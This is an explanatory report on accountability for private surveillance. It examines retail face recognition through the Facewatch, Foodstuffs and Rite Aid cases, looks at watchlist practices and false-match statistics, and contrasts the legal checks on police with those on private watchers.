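# Identification, tracking and agentic AI tools in private hands

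## How checks on private watchers differ from checks on the state

In private surveillance, someone other than the state identifies, follows or records people. Examples include a shop that scans faces at its entrance, a landlord who logs who comes and goes, and a person who secretly reads a partner's phone. Store detectives and private investigators did this work long before computers, but it was slow and too expensive to be common. Software can now recognize faces, link pseudonymous accounts to real names, track phones and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and much of it is cheap enough for a small firm or a private person. Most legal checks on surveillance were developed for the police and intelligence services and do not bind these newer users.

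On 6 August 2026, managers at a Sainsbury's supermarket in south London refused to serve Matt Arnold, who was waiting at a self-service checkout, and asked him to leave because of an alleged incident earlier that week. Asian Trader's *Sainsbury's pauses Facewatch system in East Dulwich store after customer wrongly challenged* reported that staff told him the cameras had flagged him. The shop used Facewatch, which compares each entering shopper's face with those of people it has on file for theft, violence or aggression. Sainsbury's apologized the next day and blamed human error. Retail Gazette's *Sainsbury's pauses AI facial recognition cameras after shopper wrongly ejected* reported that the company gave Arnold a £150 voucher.

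### What accountability requires

Sainsbury's explained itself quickly, but neither account mentions any outside body that made it do so. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens's 2007 article about the institutions of the European Union, gives seven conditions for accountability: there is a relationship between an actor and a forum (the person or body that hears the explanation); the actor has an obligation; the obligation is to explain and justify; the actor explains its own conduct; the forum can ask questions; it can pass judgement; and the actor may face consequences.

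The last condition is the contested one. Some scholars would count reporting and debate as enough. Bovens disagrees, arguing that the possibility of a sanction, even if no one ever imposes it, separates being held to account from merely providing information. The consequences need not be legal, and bad publicity can count. But openness alone is not enough, because information released to the world at large has no particular forum to scrutinize it. For example, a notice on a shop door announcing face recognition is open in this sense but does not require anyone to answer for using it.

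Bovens also describes a "problem of many hands", in which outsiders often cannot work out who in an organization contributed what to a bad result. In private face matching, the people involved are spread across several companies. In the Dulwich case, Facewatch maintained that it had sent a correct alert and the shop had mishandled it. TechRadar's *'Shaking from head to toe'*, published in October 2026, described two more shoppers whom shops had wrongly sent away and found the same confusion over who was to blame.

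### The checks on a public body

A police force that watches people meets at least six checks in most democracies:

- Legal authority: the force may do only what statute or common law empowers it to do.
- Warrants: before certain searches, officers must persuade a judge that they have good grounds.
- Constitutional or human-rights review: a court can rule that the surveillance broke a fundamental right, and in some countries can keep the evidence out of a trial.
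- Freedom of information: anyone can request records, and the force must release them or cite a legal ground for refusing.
- Audit: an independent office examines how the force spends its money and uses its powers.
- Elections: voters can remove the politicians who answer for the force.

The warrant is the strongest of these checks because it comes before the intrusion. In the United States it rests on the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) describes how the Supreme Court applied the amendment to phone location records in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Police had obtained 127 days of a suspect's records from phone companies with a court order but no warrant. The Court held that this was a search and that the suspect had not given up his privacy by sharing the data with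 the companies, because people need to carry a phone to take part in modern life. In June 2026 the Court extended the rule in *Chatrie v. United States*, where the data covered only a few hours. *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection* (Bomboy, 2026) explains that a police request for phone users' location data is now a search and generally needs a warrant.

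British police offer examples of the other checks. Essex police paused its live face-recognition cameras after academics found them significantly more likely to pick out Black people than members of other ethnic groups. Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* reports that the pause came to light through the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the United Kingdom's data protection regulator. In July 2026 a House of Lords committee questioned the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, about the spread of police cameras ahead of new legislation. The chair, Lord Foster, asked why it was "all taking so long", according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation*.

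Checks on the state are also imperfect. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) acknowledges that a resident of Croydon would typically have to read four pieces of legislation, a national guidance document and local policies to understand why police may scan faces on the high street. Still, a police force is subject to what Bovens calls "many eyes", and several of these overseers can make it stop.

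### What binds a private watcher

Shops, landlords and jealous ex-partners do not need statutory authority to start watching people, and they do not stand for election. Six other things constrain them, some much more strongly than others.

Data protection law, where it exists, requires anyone who processes personal data to have a lawful ground, and gives people a right to see the data an organization holds on them. It is the nearest private counterpart to the state's need for legal authority and to freedom of information law. Consumer law forbids unfair treatment of customers, and it produced the best-known American sanction in this field. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition in its stores from 2012 to 2020, and because of false matches its staff confronted or expelled customers and, in one instance, searched an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators later barred the company from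 using the technology in its stores for five years, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* recounts. Regulators can therefore hold companies to account under consumer law, though in this case the sanction came years after the harm.

Tort law, the law of civil wrongs, lets an injured person sue for damages over wrongs such as defamation or intrusion on privacy. The claimant has to know what happened, find the person responsible and pay for the case. Criminal law goes further and binds everybody. Under American federal law, it is a crime to wiretap or to use a machine to capture other people's communications without court approval, unless one party to the conversation has consented (Stevens and Doyle, *Privacy*, 2009). A camera that records only a face captures no communication, so that offence does not apply.

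Contracts let a supplier cut off a customer, and Facewatch does suspend shops while the shops review how they handle alerts. AI companies publish usage policies, which are contract terms that set out what customers may not do with their models. But the people being watched have not signed these contracts and usually cannot enforce them. The risk to its reputation can restrain a supermarket chain, but an anonymous individual faces no such risk.

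Nearly all of these checks operate after the event, and most depend on a victim or a regulator to act. Private law has hardly any equivalent of a judge who decides whether to allow a search before it happens. British data protection law requires an impact assessment before high-risk processing, but the company doing the processing writes it.

### The state action doctrine and the European contrast

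In the United States, under the state action doctrine, constitutional rights limit what government does and leave private conduct to ordinary law. The Congressional Research Service's *The Fourth Amendment and the Internet* says that the Fourth Amendment typically does not apply to a search that a private person carries out voluntarily, "however unreasonable". *Is Google a State Agent?* (Gray, 2024) quotes Justice Samuel Alito's complaint that some of the greatest threats to privacy may now come from powerful private companies, against which the amendment gives no protection. Police need a warrant to get a few hours of a stranger's phone location, while an ex-partner who obtains the same data violates no Fourth Amendment right. The ex-partner may well be committing a crime, but that depends on the statute, and punishment depends on somebody finding out.

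The amendment does apply, however, when a private party acts as an instrument of the government, and courts then have to decide how much cooperation meets that test. Cooperation is common. Egger (2020), in *Ring, Amazon Calling*, examined the partnerships between American police forces and Ring, Amazon's video-doorbell company, and saw them as forming a mass surveillance network of cameras on private front doors. Data purchases raise a similar problem. *End-Running Warrants*, a note in the *Yale Law & Policy Review*, argues that an agency's purchase of personal data on the open market is not state action in the constitutional sense. If that is right, the government can buy data it would otherwise need a warrant to get.

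In Europe, human-rights law also applies mainly to public authorities, but data protection law covers companies and public bodies alike, exempting only purely personal or household activity. The United Kingdom kept this model after it left the European Union. The law gives special protection to biometric data, meaning data from bodily features that can identify a person. Nobody may process such data to identify people except on grounds the law lists.

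The law, however, lets shops use live face recognition on wider grounds than the police. Page (2026), in *Two cameras, two rules*, imagines a walk to the supermarket during which a police van and the shop both scan the walker's face within minutes, under different rules. Police may use the technology only for law enforcement purposes. Shops rely on a substantial public interest in preventing "unlawful" acts, a term that covers civil wrongs as well as crimes, and some retailers have admitted to processing data on so-called troublemakers. Page would confine all live face recognition in public places to law enforcement purposes, and expects little disruption for most retailers, because they already cite crime to justify their cameras.

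The Home Office has proposed the opposite scope. Its new framework would cover only law enforcement and leave shops and nightclubs to existing data protection law, with the ICO as principal regulator. When the Lords committee pressed Mahmood about shop owners, the answer was "It's not an unregulated space". That is true in Britain but less so in parts of the United States, where the rules vary by state. The Spokesman-Review's *About face* (2026), about a building in Spokane that scans everyone who walks in, called the technology "virtually unregulated in Washington".

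The boundary between private and state surveillance is blurring in Britain too. *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that Facewatch would soon notify police about four seconds after a flagged shopper enters a store. A watchlist entry that a private company made under the looser private rules could then bring an officer to the store.

### Users and tools

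Not every private watcher resembles the police or a large company such as Sainsbury's. A regulator can find a venue, meaning a privately run place open to the public such as a shop, stadium or apartment building, because it has an address and a manager. An individual who tracks a partner or identifies a stranger works out of sight and has no compliance department. Small organizations, such as a local firm, a campaign group or a two-person investigative newsroom, fall between the two. They have legal duties much like a large company's, but often nobody on the staff knows what those duties are.

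Private watchers use different kinds of tools. Identification tools match a face, voice or account to a name or record. Tracking tools follow a known person or device over time. Agentic tools carry out a task from the user's description and can use the other two kinds of tool to do it.

Face matching is the most visible identification tool that shops use. Software finds a face in a camera image, and a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers, converts it into a list of numbers called a template. Developers train the network on pairs of photographs, adjusting it so that two pictures of one person score as similar and pictures of two people do not. The network learns which features to use, and it can compare faces that were never in its training data. Press accounts often describe this as measuring the distance between the eyes, which fits the systems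 of fifty years ago better than current ones.

One-to-one checking compares a face with a single claimed identity, as when a border gate compares a traveller with a passport photograph. One-to-many matching starts without a claimed identity and compares a face with every face on a list to find out who the person is. In a shop, the system compares everyone who enters with a list of stored faces, called a watchlist, and raises an alert when the similarity score passes a chosen number, the match threshold. An alert that links a person to someone else's entry is a false match, and each extra name on the watchlist adds another chance of one. Unlike travellers at a border gate, shoppers may not know about the check or cooperate by looking at the camera.

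An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, that can use tools such as a browser or a code runner to carry out a task in many steps. The user states a goal, and the model writes an instruction for one of its tools, such as a web search. Ordinary software executes the instruction and returns the result as text, which the model reads before writing the next instruction. This repeats until the model produces an answer or reaches a limit. The user doesn't have to approve or even see these steps, so a person can have an agent search for information about someone else without knowing which records it opened.

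### The argument for new checks

The case for regulating private watchers more tightly usually takes this form:

1. Identification, tracking and agentic tools give private users powers that mainly states once held.
2. Such powers call for checks, whoever holds them.
3. The existing checks attach to the state.
4. So private users of these tools need new checks.

The first premise is partly an empirical claim about how well and how cheaply the tools work. *What a face match in a shop proves*, *Identifying strangers at low cost*, *Stalkerware and covert tracking* and *AI agents that act for one person or a small organization* test it. The premise also needs qualifying, because private users have gained the state's capacity to know things about people but not its capacity to punish them, except where they pass the information on. American police arrested Christopher Gatlin after a face-recognition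 system wrongly proposed him as a suspect, and he spent 17 months in custody. No supermarket can hold anyone in custody for 17 months.

Someone might therefore reject the second premise and hold that checks should depend on whether a watcher can coerce people, not on what it knows about them. The strength of this objection depends largely on how badly exclusion and exposure hurt people, which *Being put on a shop's watchlist and getting off it* covers. *Private watching as a check on power* considers a different worry, that rules against private watching could also protect officials whom citizens have good reason to watch.

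The third premise is false as it stands. Data protection law, consumer law and criminal law all bind private users, and in Britain one regulator supervises both police vans and shops that scan faces. A more careful version would be that the checks on private users come late, depend on victims who may not know they are victims, and weaken as the user gets smaller and harder to find. *When a venue may scan faces: notice, consent and proportionality*, *How AI companies' usage policies draw the line* and *Who should answer for harm: users, venues, makers and platforms* test that version. Even if it holds, the conclusion does not necessarily follow, because better enforcement of the old rules might be enough without new ones. *What the evidence supports* returns to that choice.

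## What a face match in a shop proves

A face-recognition alert establishes only that a frame of video and an image on the watchlist got a similarity score above the match threshold. To conclude that the customer in front of them once stole from the shop, staff also have to accept that the two images show the same person, that this person did what the watchlist entry describes, and that the customer they are approaching is the one who set off the alert.

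SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026) recounts two British cases in which the supplier denied any fault in the matching. Staff at a Sainsbury's in Elephant and Castle made Warren Rajah leave after an alert about somebody else. A B&M store in Cardiff barred Byron Long for stealing £75 worth of goods on an earlier visit, although CCTV confirmed that he had paid for his only item, a £7 packet of cat treats. More accurate software would not have helped Long, because the accusation on file was false.

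### Where errors enter

The first errors can occur at enrolment, when staff add a face to the watchlist. They may misjudge what happened, as in Long's case, or choose a bad picture. Enrolment images often come from security cameras or phones. A template made from a blurred face keeps little of what distinguishes one person from another, so many strangers can score close to it.

Longer watchlists also produce more false matches. If each comparison has a small probability *p* of producing a false match, a face compared with *N* entries has a probability of roughly *N* × *p* of being falsely matched. If *p* is one in ten million, about one innocent shopper in 100,000 will set off an alert when the list has 100 people, and about one in 200 when it has 50,000. A chain that pools the watchlists of hundreds of branches therefore exposes each customer to a much higher risk of a false match than a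 branch that keeps its own list, even with the same software.

The operator also chooses the threshold. Raising it reduces false matches, but the system misses more people who are on the list, especially those with poor stored images. No setting removes both kinds of error. A similarity score of 90% does not mean a 90% chance that the two images show the same person, because that chance depends partly on how often listed people come into the shop.

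After the alert, a person is supposed to compare the two images and decide whether they match. The College of Policing's *Terminology*, part of its guidance for British forces, separates two outcomes that shops often blur. A false alert is one that the operator rejects before anyone speaks to the person, while a confirmed false alert is one that turns out to be wrong only after an officer has stopped somebody. Retailers more often publish the number of confirmed matches, meaning alerts that staff checked and accepted as correct. Staff often make these judgements quickly, and they can be wrong.

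### The Foodstuffs trial

The most complete public record of face recognition in ordinary shops comes from New Zealand. Foodstuffs North Island, a co-operative with more than 300 supermarkets, had used the technology in some of them since at least 2018. The country's Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, recommended that it run a proper trial before going further, and he opened an inquiry alongside the trial. The trial ran in 25 supermarkets from 8 February to 7 September 2024.

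According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner, the company designed its safeguards with feedback from the regulator. The system immediately deleted the images of people who did not match. Staff could add people to a watchlist only for seriously harmful behaviour, particularly violence, and could not add anyone under 18 or anyone they thought vulnerable. Stores did not share their watchlists, which kept the lists short. Two trained employees had to verify each alert before anyone acted on it. Partway through, the stores raised the match threshold from 90% to 92.5%.

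The cameras made 225,972,004 scans, with many shoppers scanned more than once. These produced 1,742 alerts, of which staff confirmed 1,208 as matches.

Whether the system made the shops safer is harder to establish. Scarlatti, the analytics firm that evaluated the trial, estimated that it cut serious harmful behaviour by 16%, or about 100 events such as assaults, abuse and disorderly conduct. In Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* (2024), Scarlatti's director, Adam Barker, attributes about half of the reduction to staff approaching repeat offenders and the rest to deterrence.

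That estimate depends on what would have happened without the cameras. The plan was to compare the 25 stores with others that had no face recognition, but the comparison stores gradually stopped reporting regularly. *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, Mary Sagen's guest post for the New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties, cites the inquiry report on this. The evaluator had to rely instead on how outcomes changed over time in stores that had not been chosen at random. This is a serious weakness because if the company chose stores with unusually bad recent records, for instance, their numbers would probably have improved somewhat anyway.

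Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial* criticised the company's preliminary claim that the trial had prevented 130 incidents of abuse and assault in 25 stores, because Foodstuffs had reported only 130 such incidents across all 320 of its stores in an earlier six-month period. The final estimate has the same problem. If 100 prevented events are 16% of the total, the 25 stores would have had more than 600 events without the cameras, or about 25 each, while the earlier figure works out at less than one for every two stores. The two figures can't be counts of the same thing. The evaluator's category was broader, since it included disorderly conduct, and stores in a trial may also record more carefully. Foodstuffs refused Consumer NZ's request for the data that would have settled the matter.

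Webster's inquiry, published in June 2025, found that the trial complied with the Privacy Act. Scanning every visitor's face was highly intrusive, but the safeguards reduced the intrusion to an acceptable level, and the technology effectively reduced harmful behaviour, especially serious violence. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025) adds that the results "need to be treated with a degree of caution". One reason is that developers overseas built the technology without training data for the New Zealand population. Webster could not be completely confident that bias, including against Māori and Pacific people, had been dealt with, and so made human checks a condition of using the technology.

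The finding of compliance therefore covers only this trial with these safeguards, not face recognition in shops generally. *When a venue may scan faces: notice, consent and proportionality* discusses the Australian ruling on the hardware chain Bunnings and whether the benefit justifies scanning everyone.

Foodstuffs kept the system. Its *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) puts the threshold at 93% and gives the evaluator's updated estimates up to July 2026: 13% less serious harm, 23% less shoplifting and 31% fewer breaches of trespass notices. The serious-harm estimate is a little lower than the trial's but covers a much longer period. The Otago Daily Times' *Facial recognition tech trialled at Briscoes, Rebel Sport* reports that Foodstuffs North Island and its South Island sister company now use the technology permanently in 28 supermarkets.

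### One set of errors, several error rates

Staff did not confirm 534 of the trial's 1,742 alerts. If all 534 were false matches, 31% of alerts were wrong, but the system made only about 2.4 false matches per million across nearly 226 million scans.

They differ so much because hardly anyone who walks into a supermarket is on its watchlist. Staff confirmed a match about once in every 187,000 scans. When the people a system looks for are that rare, even a tiny error rate among everybody else produces false alerts in numbers comparable to the true ones. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. The base rate is how common the thing you are looking for is.

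The share of alerts that are correct is the system's precision. If *t* is the number of true alerts per million scans and *f* the number of false ones, then

precision = *t* / (*t* + *f*).

In the trial *t* was about 5.3 and *f* about 2.4, so precision was 5.3 / 7.7, or 69%. In a supermarket where people on the watchlist turn up a tenth as often, the same software at the same threshold would still have an *f* of 2.4, but *t* would fall to 0.53. Precision would drop to 18%, so more than four alerts in five would be wrong. A shop with few repeat offenders should therefore trust its alerts less than a shop with many, and a supplier's precision figure from a high-crime branch does not carry over to it.

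These figures also show that the threshold is a poor guide to reliability. Foodstuffs describes its setting as an "accuracy level", and the regulator described it as the likelihood of the images matching. If a score of 90% meant a 90% chance of being right, staff should have confirmed at least nine in ten alerts, but they confirmed seven in ten.

An unconfirmed alert may still be correct. Sagen, citing the inquiry report, counts 104 alerts for which the stores' notes were unclear or incomplete. If all of these were correct matches that staff failed to record, precision rises to about 75%. But the scans include repeats, so the error rate is higher per visit than per scan. If each visit produced ten scans, 2.4 errors per million scans would be 24 per million visits. Alert counts cannot be used to measure recall, the share of listed people the system catches, because a listed person it misses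 sets off no alert.

Shoppers care most about the chance of being wrongly confronted. Staff approached people after roughly half of the alerts, and Scarlatti noted that they approached nine people by mistake and asked two of them to leave. The four rates below all come from the same trial.

| Errors | Out of | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 534 unconfirmed alerts | 225,972,004 scans | 2.4 per million |
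| 534 unconfirmed alerts | 1,742 alerts | 31% |
| 9 people wrongly approached | 1,742 alerts | 0.5% |
| 9 people wrongly approached | about 870 approaches | 1% |

When the trial ended, the company counted one misidentification and four cases in which staff established a customer's identity only after speaking to them. Consumer NZ pointed out that all five were misidentifications, and that the company should divide them by the number of people staff approached, not by the number of alerts. That raised the rate from 1 in 1,750 to 1 in 175. With the final count of nine misidentifications, it is about 1 in 97.

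### What "99.98% accurate" leaves out

Facewatch, the supplier in both Rajah's case and Long's, advertises 99.98% accuracy. The implied error rate of 0.02% is hard to interpret until the company says what it is a percentage of. If it is 0.02% of scans, a trial the size of the New Zealand one would produce about 45,000 errors. Asian Trader reports that Facewatch sent 57,111 alerts in June 2026, its busiest month. If the rate is 0.02% of alerts, about 11 of those were errors.

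In *Facial recognition* (2026), the computer scientist Alan Dix applies the claim to the whole country. He assumes that 55 million British adults each visit a shop once a day, which makes about 20 billion visits a year, and uses Facewatch's own estimate of 2 million shoplifting incidents. So about one visit in 10,000 involves a theft. If 0.02% of visits, or two in 10,000, produced a false alert, shops would flag two innocent people for every theft.

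Facewatch's accuracy figure probably refers to alerts. *Facewatch launches crime platform with police alerts* (Salivio, 2026) reports the company's explanation that two algorithms and then a human reviewer check each match, "producing 99.98% operational accuracy" before the alert goes to the shop. This reading is much more favourable to the company, but it is unclear how anyone would know that an alert was wrong, since an error that no customer or employee reports looks the same as a correct alert. The figure also covers only what happens before an alert is sent, so the alert that led staff to Rajah would count as accurate. So would Long's, if the face that set it off really was Long's.

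A per-scan accuracy rate can reveal little about how often alerts are correct. Biometric Update reported that Essex police's live cameras produced 61 alerts, 60 of them correct, and gave their accuracy as 99.9997%. According to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026), the British Transport Police scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations in 2026 and got one alert, which was false. One error in 330,000 scans is also 99.9997% accuracy, the same rate as in Essex, even though the only alert was wrong.

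The College of Policing does define its false alert rate, as false alerts divided by everyone who passes the cameras. Its guide figure is 0.1%. That may suit a police van parked on a high street for an afternoon, with officers ready to handle each alert, but at the scale of the Foodstuffs trial it would allow about 226,000 false alerts.

### Rite Aid

Unlike the systems described in New Zealand, Rite Aid's face recognition system had almost no safeguards, according to the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection regulator. In December 2023 the commission filed a complaint against Rite Aid and settled the case with an agreed order that banned the company from using face recognition for five years. CBS News' *Rite Aid "covert surveillance program" falsely ID'd customers as shoplifters, FTC says* reports that Rite Aid disputed the allegations and described the system as a pilot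 in a limited number of stores. Because the case was settled, no court ruled on the facts. The account of the company's conduct below is therefore based on allegations, but Rite Aid accepted the duties in the order.

The FTC alleges errors at every step from enrolment to confrontation. Rite Aid told store security to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and its watchlist grew to tens of thousands of people. Many of the pictures were poor, including screenshots from security footage and photographs from employees' phones. One vendor had warned that an enrolment without a good photograph is not useful. Rite Aid never asked its first vendor whether anyone had tested the system for accuracy, and used it even though the vendor expressly refused to vouch for its accuracy.

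If the allegations are right, the system's results were implausible. Over five days it sent more than 900 alerts to more than 130 stores, from New York to Seattle, all for one stored image. In another case, employees in the Bronx uploaded a photograph in May 2020 that produced more than 1,000 alerts over the next few months, 99% of them in the Los Angeles area. Four of these alerts placed the same person in New York and California stores within 24 hours. The photograph accounted for nearly 5% of all alerts in the period, which implies a total of around 20,000, compared with 1,742 in seven months at the New Zealand stores.

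Anyone could see that one person could not be in 130 shops from coast to coast, but Rite Aid had no procedure for noticing. The FTC alleges that the company didn't track false matches or keep accurate records of what happened after an alert. Without that information, nobody can calculate the system's precision, which is why the complaint refers to thousands of false positives without giving a rate.

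Staff nonetheless acted on the alerts. Most watchlist entries came with instructions to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused. After an employee searched an 11-year-old girl, her mother reported missing work because the girl was so distraught. Manatt's *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition*, a law firm's summary of the complaint, reports that the system matched a Black woman to a picture that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". Employees called the police and asked the woman to leave before they realized the mistake.

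Besides the ban, the order requires Rite Aid to delete the images it collected, along with any algorithms it developed from them. It also covers any other automated biometric security system that the company may want to use. Rite Aid would have to:

- test such a system before using it, monitor it afterwards, and shut it down if it cannot control the risks to customers
- notify people when it enrols them, and again when it takes action against them because of an alert
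- investigate complaints and answer them in writing
- put up clear notices in its stores
- delete biometric information within five years

All three commissioners voted for the settlement, and one of them, Alvaro Bedoya, called these duties "a baseline". The duties bind only Rite Aid, but other American retailers can read them as a warning about what the regulator considers unfair.

### Errors by race and sex

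The FTC alleges that Black, Asian, Latino and women customers were especially likely to be falsely matched at Rite Aid. There seem to have been two causes. The FTC press release describes more false positives in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas than in mainly white ones, which suggests that the system worked less well there. The company also put the system mostly in places where such customers shopped, although about 80% of its stores were in areas where white residents were the largest group. Even software that made mistakes equally often for everyone would have harmed Black and Asian customers more if the cameras were mainly in the shops they used.

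The Federation of American Scientists, in its 2026 review of the field, treats it as known that these systems make more errors on some populations. The usual explanation is that a network trained on few faces from a group is worse at telling members of that group apart, so it gives pairs of different people higher similarity scores. Using one threshold for everyone then produces more false matches for that group. The make-up of the watchlist adds to the effect, since people are mostly falsely matched with strangers of the same sex and similar age and ethnicity. If a shop's list contains a disproportionate number of Māori faces, Māori shoppers will face more false matches than others even if the algorithm works equally well for every group.

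There is little evidence from actual shops. The Foodstuffs trial could have provided some, but the company, citing privacy, did not record the ethnicity of the people whom staff wrongly approached. Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori data and AI ethicist, told Consumer NZ that staff could have noted a person's apparent background without asking. The best-known person wrongly approached was a Māori woman whom a Rotorua supermarket barred even though she showed identification. She later took a discrimination claim to the Human Rights Review Tribunal, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

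Nine people would have been too few to compare groups in any case. The 534 unconfirmed alerts would have been a much better sample if staff had noted the apparent skin tone of the person in each one. Webster now expects the company to monitor how skin tone affects the system's accuracy and the way stores respond. Foodstuffs points out that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an American government laboratory, has tested the software for accuracy and demographic bias. Those tests are useful evidence about the algorithm, but they can't cover a particular supermarket's images, lists and lighting.

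### How well people check

Retailers and regulators both rely on the human check to catch the software's mistakes. In New Zealand, staff declined to confirm hundreds of alerts, so the check caught a lot. But it is harder than it looks, because the software has already filtered out everyone who doesn't resemble a listed person. The employee therefore sees either the right person or an unusually good lookalike, usually has little time, and knows that the system has picked this face out of thousands. Webster's office calls the temptation to accept the match the "computer says yes" risk. A second checker helps only if they examine the images properly and don't simply agree with the first.

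The Foodstuffs trial suggests that about 1% of the approaches made by trained pairs of staff are mistakes. That is probably an underestimate. Sagen reports up to 13 cases in which the checks failed, and another 31 in which staff approached someone without recording whether the match was right. If all 44 were mistakes, the rate would be about 5%. For another 73 alerts, the notes don't make clear whether staff approached anyone. Sagen goes too far in treating all of these as failures, because a missing note doesn't show that staff accused the wrong person. But the true rate is unknown because of poor record-keeping.

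The evaluator attributed all nine known mistakes to the human process. This is accurate in that somebody could have stopped each one, but it makes the technology look better than it is, because without the alert nobody would have been checking that customer's face. According to Sagen, the evaluator's best judgement was that face recognition probably makes false approaches more likely because staff approach more people. Guards who work from memory also sometimes pick out the wrong customer, so a fair comparison would need their error rate as well.

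Records elsewhere show fewer errors but are less informative. Foodstuffs South Island counted 531 confirmed matches and no misidentifications or false positives in three Christchurch stores between October 2025 and January 2026. That is nearly nine times as many per store each month as in the North Island trial. A higher base rate improves precision but cannot bring false alerts down to zero, so either the stores' settings and images were much better than in the trial or staff did not record the alerts they dismissed.

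The consequences of a weak check are more serious when police act on the match. The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026 that involved a mistaken face match. Most of those arrested were Black, and the federation judged that such errors are "as much human as machine". Good checking also costs money. In 1News' *Foodstuffs successfully trials facial recognition*, Consumer NZ chief executive Jon Duffy said businesses without Foodstuffs' size and resources may struggle to meet the Privacy Act's requirements in the same way. For example, a corner shop with one person on the till cannot have two trained employees verify every alert.

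## Being put on a shop's watchlist and getting off it

Every alert follows from someone's earlier decision to put a person on the watchlist. Exclusion, a venue's decision to keep a particular person out, can be unfair even if every match is correct, and better software only enforces an unfair ban more reliably. If a guard lists a customer out of spite, that customer will set off accurate alerts for as long as the entry lasts.

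To judge an exclusion, you need to know who decided on it, on what evidence, how long it lasts, how many premises it covers, and whether the person can appeal. In British shops the answers depend mostly on Facewatch, whose customers include B&M, Home Bargains, Sports Direct, Farmfoods and Spar. Retail Gazette's *Shop facial recognition cameras triggered record repeat offender alerts* reports that the company sent 516,739 alerts in 2025, about twice as many as in 2024. The Guardian reported in May 2026 that it had sent more than 50,000 in one month. Retail Systems' *Retailers' AI facial recognition technology 'falsely accusing' shoppers of theft* gives the month as March, while Retail Gazette's *Shoppers wrongly accused of theft by facial recognition systems* gives it as "last month", which would be April. Asian Trader's *Facewatch alerts retailers to nearly 300,000 repeat offender visits*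 reports that the number has since risen, to 55,462 in May and slightly more in June.

More shops have installed the cameras, so a rise in alerts does not necessarily mean more crime. SC Media's *Sainsbury's expands facial recognition use to combat shoplifting* (2026) reported that Sainsbury's planned to expand facial recognition from about 55 stores to 200 by the end of 2026.

### Who decides, and on what evidence

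A shop employee starts an entry by reporting an incident and uploading a picture of the suspect. Facewatch keeps the faces its cameras detect for up to seven days, so staff can also list someone after reviewing the footage. According to Facewatch's *Our Commitment to Personal Privacy*, the report must include a formal witness statement showing that an offence took place and that there are reasonable grounds to suspect this person. Facewatch checks every report against both requirements. It generally does not list people who appear to be under 18, or 80 or older, unless their behaviour threatens someone's safety.

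Reasonable suspicion is roughly what a British police officer needs to arrest someone. After an arrest, other people test the suspicion, and most suspects soon learn what it is. But Facewatch's reviewer reads only the shop's account. The company says it informs people through signs at the entrance and its online privacy notice. Without the individual notice that the Rite Aid order requires, a listed person may therefore learn of the accusation only when an employee approaches them. Press reports often call everyone on Facewatch's list a "known offender", which is wrong for anyone who has not been convicted.

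The review does not catch every false accusation. B&M barred Byron Long over a theft that the shop's own CCTV showed had not happened. When he complained to Facewatch, it replied that authorized users submit the data and "must confirm the accuracy of the information provided" (Shipton, 2026, *Information Commissioner probes facial recognition case where shopper was wrongly accused*). Facewatch had suspended the user responsible. Long's entry had passed review, so the reviewer either never saw the footage or did not look at it closely.

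People may be put on a watchlist out of malice as well as carelessness. Big Brother Watch's *Innocent people are being wrongly placed on facial recognition watchlists* (2026) reports a former security guard's claim that shops using Facewatch had listed innocent people for "malicious reasons". One guard's account cannot show how common this is, but a process that relies mainly on the accuser's statement offers little protection against an accuser who lies.

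### How far an entry reaches and how long it lasts

Facewatch, not the shop, decides which other premises receive alerts about a listed person. Facewatch presents this as a benefit to the shops that use it, which need not "worry about the responsibility of taking the sharing decision". In 2022, Biometric Update's *Facewatch counters Big Brother Watch's biometric surveillance claims, plans expansion* gave the distances as up to eight miles from the original shop in London and up to 46 miles in the countryside. A circle with a 46-mile radius covers about 6,600 square miles, roughly four-fifths the size of Wales. Facewatch's privacy notice now refers only to a defined area relevant to the shop and the crime, without giving distances.

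Facewatch's notice gives two accounts of the human check before an alert goes out. According to one passage, Facewatch sends the alert if the similarity is at least 99% or if one of its analysts thinks the faces match. According to another, a trained employee checks every alert. In either case, the shop then receives the stored pictures, the similarity percentage, the type of offence and any warning, for example about violence.

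Facewatch lets each customer open only the incident reports that it submitted itself. An employee in a second shop can therefore judge whether the face matches but, without seeing the evidence, has to rely on the first shop's accusation.

An entry stays on the list for up to 12 months after the person's last recorded incident, or two years if the incident involved a weapon, an assault causing bodily harm or a threat of either. The notice sets the same 12-month limit for all other incidents, however minor. That limit would have applied to the 64-year-old woman in Big Brother Watch's *My mum is "scared to go shopping alone"* (2025), whom Home Bargains wrongly listed for stealing less than £1 worth of paracetamol.

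Facewatch also deletes an incident if the authorities find that there was no crime, a court acquits the person or the case is dropped. This doesn't help someone if the shop never reports the alleged theft to the police.

### Three ways to be wrongly thrown out

After the Guardian's report, Facewatch's chief executive, Nick Fisher, apologized to the shoppers and blamed human error in the shops, not the technology. He said "these three errors" were extremely rare among more than 500,000 alerts a year, but those were only the cases put to the company. Big Brother Watch says 21 wrongly flagged people contacted it in a year, and that total leaves out anyone who didn't come forward.

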